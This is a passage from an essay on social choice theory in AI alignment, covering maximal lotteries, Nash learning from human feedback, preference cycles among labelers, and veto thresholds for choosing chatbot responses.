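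The simulated vote doesn't need a ranking, but this alone doesn't remove Arrow's problem because, as Conitzer and colleagues note, a similar theorem applies to rules that only choose an outcome. They conclude that a rule based on rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Their two designs are proposals, and how well the second works would depend on how accurately a model can predict the views of people who weren't asked.

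Later work has mostly extended this debate without settling it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences implicitly contains a collective decision rule, so developers can't avoid choosing one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) addresses the difficulty that the options may be whole AI models with vast numbers of internal settings. It compares these models by their effects on people, so that existing results from social choice theory apply.

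### Choosing by lottery

A group can also respond to a cycle by choosing at random, with probabilities that depend on the votes. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no single option or other lottery can beat on average. To compare a lottery with an option, we average the majority margins between that option and each possible draw, weighted by the probability of the draw.

Among the nine voters, a beats b by 3 votes, b beats c by 5 and c beats a by 1. If the lottery chooses the options with probabilities p(a), p(b) and p(c), its average margins are as follows.

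- Against a: p(c) − 3p(b)
- Against b: 3p(a) − 5p(c)
- Against c: 5p(b) − p(a)

None of these may be negative. Setting all three to zero gives p(c) = 3p(b) and p(a) = 5p(b), so a gets 5/9, b gets 1/9 and c gets 3/9. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. This is the only solution, because maximal lotteries are unique when the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent (Brandl and Brandt, 2026, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*).

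If a menu also contains every lottery over its options, some lottery is always unbeaten, even when majority preferences form a cycle.

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, avoid Arrow's impossibility by dropping transitivity and aggregating preferences over lotteries. They keep independence and the Pareto principle, and require the preferences to satisfy continuity, convexity and a symmetry condition. Only one rule meets these conditions and treats everyone equally when the domain allows any ranking of the options themselves. It compares lotteries by their average majority margins, so its best outcomes are maximal lotteries.

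The rule also satisfies contraction and expansion consistency for menus of lotteries. If b withdraws, the nine voters choose c for certain, even though a was more likely before. This violates neither condition, because the original lottery gave b a 1/9 chance and is therefore no longer on the menu.

The theorem depends on the strong assumption that a person prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give the better result, however much is at stake. Such a person would give up a safe answer for a lottery with a 60 percent chance of a slightly better answer and a 40 percent chance of a dangerous one. For medical advice, that seems a good reason to reject the assumption, or at least to remove dangerous answers before drawing lots.

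Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) brought a similar idea to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training then looks for a policy, meaning a probability for each response to each prompt, that does best against its strongest rival:

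π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. With one prompt, finitely many responses and no other restriction on training, the solution is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that with this penalty the solution is unique but may no longer be a maximal lottery.

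Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people, each of whom cares about only one pair of responses. The first prefers response 2 to 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If 32 percent of people belong to the first type and 34 percent to each of the others, pure reward maximization always gives response 1. If the shares change to 34, 33 and 33 percent, it always gives response 2. The lottery gives every response a probability of about a third in both cases.

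A maximal lottery doesn't generally choose responses in proportion to their support. If 51 percent of people prefer one of two responses, it always chooses that one. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) describe five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda count chooses red, by 7 points to blue's 6, but a maximal lottery always chooses blue, even though two of the five people rank it last.

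Halpern and colleagues report a stronger argument for these lotteries. Suppose each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each response, and η measures how reliably people pick the response that benefits them more. When η is large, the best response can, in the worst case, have an average benefit at least about η times that of the Borda winner. For a maximal lottery, the worst-case factor is at most about η/2, and no method that uses only one anonymous comparison from each person can guarantee a smaller one. These worst-case proofs don't establish which method gives better answers to ordinary questions.

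### How often responses form cycles

If cycles were very rare, the choice between scores and lotteries would matter less. Liu and colleagues prove that some cycle is almost certain when there are enough responses. With a fixed number of at least three labelers (the people who compare responses) and n responses, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that may depend on the number of labelers.

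The result assumes that each labeler independently draws a complete ranking from the same Luce model. In this model, every response has a positive weight, and the labeler fills each place in the ranking by drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between fixed limits as the number of responses grows, so new responses can't be overwhelmingly better or worse than the old ones.

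A cycle among bad responses need not matter, so Liu and colleagues also study the probability that one response beats every other by majority. This probability also falls to zero as the number of responses grows. With nine labelers, having ten times as many responses makes such a winner roughly six times less likely, ignoring logarithmic factors.

But these cycles come from the small number of labelers. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen person prefers x to y with probability equal to x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in another form, so a reward model could represent the whole population perfectly. If we kept adding labelers for the same responses, the cycles would almost certainly disappear, provided all the weights differed.

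The theorem is thus a reason to be cautious about majorities in small panels, but it doesn't show that public opinion about chatbot responses is cyclic. Public opinion could still be cyclic if the population contains groups with different values, like the three blocs among our nine voters. The Luce model leaves out such groups. To find out how common these cycles are, someone would have to collect many people's views on the same sets of responses.

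### When a ranking is worth having

The best case for a ranking applies to AI agents that make a series of decisions. Suppose an agent manages the building that our nine voters own, and chooses its use every morning by drawing from the maximal lottery. Consecutive draws differ with probability 46/81, so the agent would change the building's use on about 57 percent of days and pay the contractor each time. It could avoid this by drawing once and keeping the result.

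In reply to the money pump, Brandl and Brandt point out that someone who can choose any lottery has no reason to trade away their favourite. This is true before the draw. But if the lottery selects b, the voters still prefer a to b by 6 to 3, so the agent also needs a rule against reopening the decision.

A ranking alone isn't enough for planning under uncertainty either. To weigh a small chance of a disaster against a likely benefit, the agent needs to know how far apart the outcomes are. Reward scores provide numbers for this, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* explains that their absolute values have no meaning as probabilities. The differences between scores come from how often people prefer one response to another, which may be a poor measure of how much is at stake.

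Scores are also convenient when the menu keeps changing. A system can generate 100 new responses, score them in any order and pick the highest. Comparing every pair would take 4,950 comparisons, and a knockout tournament would let the order affect the winner. But agenda control is still possible at an earlier stage, because anyone who controls the training sample can influence the scores by adding paraphrases.

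An auditor may find 100 scores easier to check than thousands of comparisons, but the comparisons are more informative because they show which majorities the system goes against. A developer could keep the comparisons for audits even if the system uses scores.

Many chatbot tasks don't need a lasting ranking, because the user asks a question, gets an answer and leaves. Standard reward models don't rank answers to different questions in any meaningful way, since people compare only responses to the same prompt. The user can reasonably demand an acceptable answer, chosen by a rule that the developer adopted in advance and can explain.

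*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate norms suited to its social role, and that the system should follow those norms rather than an aggregate of preferences. A tutor and a search assistant could then answer the same homework question differently, since a tutor may have good reason to withhold the solution. This makes a single ranking for all purposes unnecessary, but people may disagree about the norms and will still need a collective way to settle them.

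### Vetoes with millions of people

High voting thresholds don't work well when the number of options is practically unlimited. The threshold needed to rule out cycles rises with the number of options, and with a million people and a million responses, it reaches unanimity. A language model can produce more responses than that, so this approach would give every person a veto.

Almost every pair of responses would then tie, and the outcome would depend on how the system broke ties. If it kept the original model's behaviour, the vetoes would mainly protect whatever the developer started with. If it refused to answer, one objector could stop it from saying anything.

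Limited vetoes are more practical. For example, a developer might let a medical board exclude dangerous advice. The harm prevented can justify such a veto, but cycles can still arise among the remaining responses.

The system could instead use a short menu for each question, as in the simulated votes that Conitzer and colleagues propose. With eight candidate responses and a panel of 1,000 simulated people, requiring 876 votes for one response to beat another rules out cycles. That threshold would often leave many ties, so a rule such as Split Cycle, which uses the margins of the 28 pairwise votes, would usually be more decisive. Under either rule, the panel can choose only from the eight responses the language model happened to generate.
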